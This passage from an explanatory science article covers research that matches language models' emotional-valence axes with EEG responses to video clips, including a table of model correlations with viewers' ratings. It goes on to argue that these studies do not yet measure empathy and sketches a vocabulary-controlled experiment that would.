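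The brain data were scalp recordings of electrical activity (EEG) from 123 people watching 28 emotional video clips. The researchers used a written description of each clip to find its position on the model's valence axis. They then tried to predict that position from the average EEG response, leaving out one clip at a time. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the correlation between predicted and actual positions was 0.80, compared with 0.07 for a random direction.

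The correlation with brain activity barely changed with model size, staying between 0.78 and 0.81 across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models' valence axes were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.995 between sizes, so their match with the brain could hardly have varied. There was also little room to improve, because the EEG data predicted people's own ratings of pleasantness only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.86.

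The type of model mattered much more. The table shows how closely the clips' positions on each model's valence axis matched viewers' average pleasantness ratings.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correlation with viewers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 0.56 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 0.933 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 | 0.128 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.276 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.935 |
| Gemma | 27 | 0.807 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.715 |
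| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.937 |

The smallest Qwen3 model did about as well as the largest, and much better than older models of a similar size. Radwan and colleagues conclude that the axis comes from modern training methods and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The choice of layer may explain some of the other differences. The researchers read every model at its second-to-last layer, but in Gemma 4 the axis was clearest in the first layer.

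Despite the correlation of 0.80, the match with brain activity is also narrow. At the electrode and frequency with the strongest signal, it came entirely from nine clips that provoked anger, amusement or tenderness, and the correlation for the other 19 clips was −0.02. The signal was strongest at the back of the head, near the visual cortex, and Radwan and colleagues attribute it to the visual processing of highly arousing clips. Angry scenes tend to look different from tender ones, so the EEG may partly reflect the clips' visual content.

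The researchers also tried to use information such as the valence axis to train networks that recognise emotions from EEG. None of the 25 methods improved accuracy, and 16 significantly reduced it. The networks had already learned to separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions using the labels alone. This suggests that the overlap between the language models and the brain data was mostly this basic distinction, which even small models make well.

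### Why this doesn't yet measure empathy

None of these studies compares models of different sizes with brain recordings from an empathy task, such as watching someone in pain. Du and colleagues used some videos of people suffering, but their brain comparison combined these with videos of food, scenery and extreme sports.

The trend for ordinary stories doesn't show whether larger models better predict brain activity related to empathy. Much of the brain's response to a story depends on its words, grammar and topic, so an overall score may reveal little about empathy. Suppose empathy accounts for 5% of the repeatable variation in a recording and other factors for 95%. A small model predicts 40% of each part, for an overall score of 40%. A larger model predicts 60% of the variation from other factors but only 20% of the variation from empathy. Its overall score is higher, at 0.95 × 60% + 0.05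 × 20% = 58%, even though its score for empathy is half the small model's.

The recordings may also come from the wrong brain areas for studying empathy. *Scale matters* selected electrodes where static word vectors could predict the brain's activity. This is a sensible way to choose sites for studying language, but research on empathy for pain focuses on the anterior insula and anterior cingulate. A model could get better at predicting activity at the selected electrodes without getting better at predicting activity in those two regions.

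Larger Pythia models matched the brain's processing of stories better than smaller ones did, but six sizes of Qwen3 matched its response to simple pleasantness equally well. The models and brain recordings differed, so the contrast could have other causes. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a model that matches the brain better on language will also match it better on pleasantness.

A better experiment would scan people while they read about others in pain, then test several sizes of one model family on the same stories. Stories about injuries contain distinctive words, so the researchers would need to measure what the model adds to a simpler prediction based on vocabulary:

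gain = *R*²(vocabulary and activations) − *R*²(vocabulary alone)

*R*² is the share of variation in brain activity that the regression predicts in new data. If vocabulary predicts 10% of the variation in anterior insula activity and adding the model's activations raises this to 13%, the gain is 3 percentage points. The researchers could then check whether the gain increases with model size, and whether it increases more for stories about suffering than for equally vivid stories in which nobody suffers.

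Even a large gain would be evidence only of cognitive empathy, because a model's activations could predict people's responses to an injury just by representing how serious the injury is.
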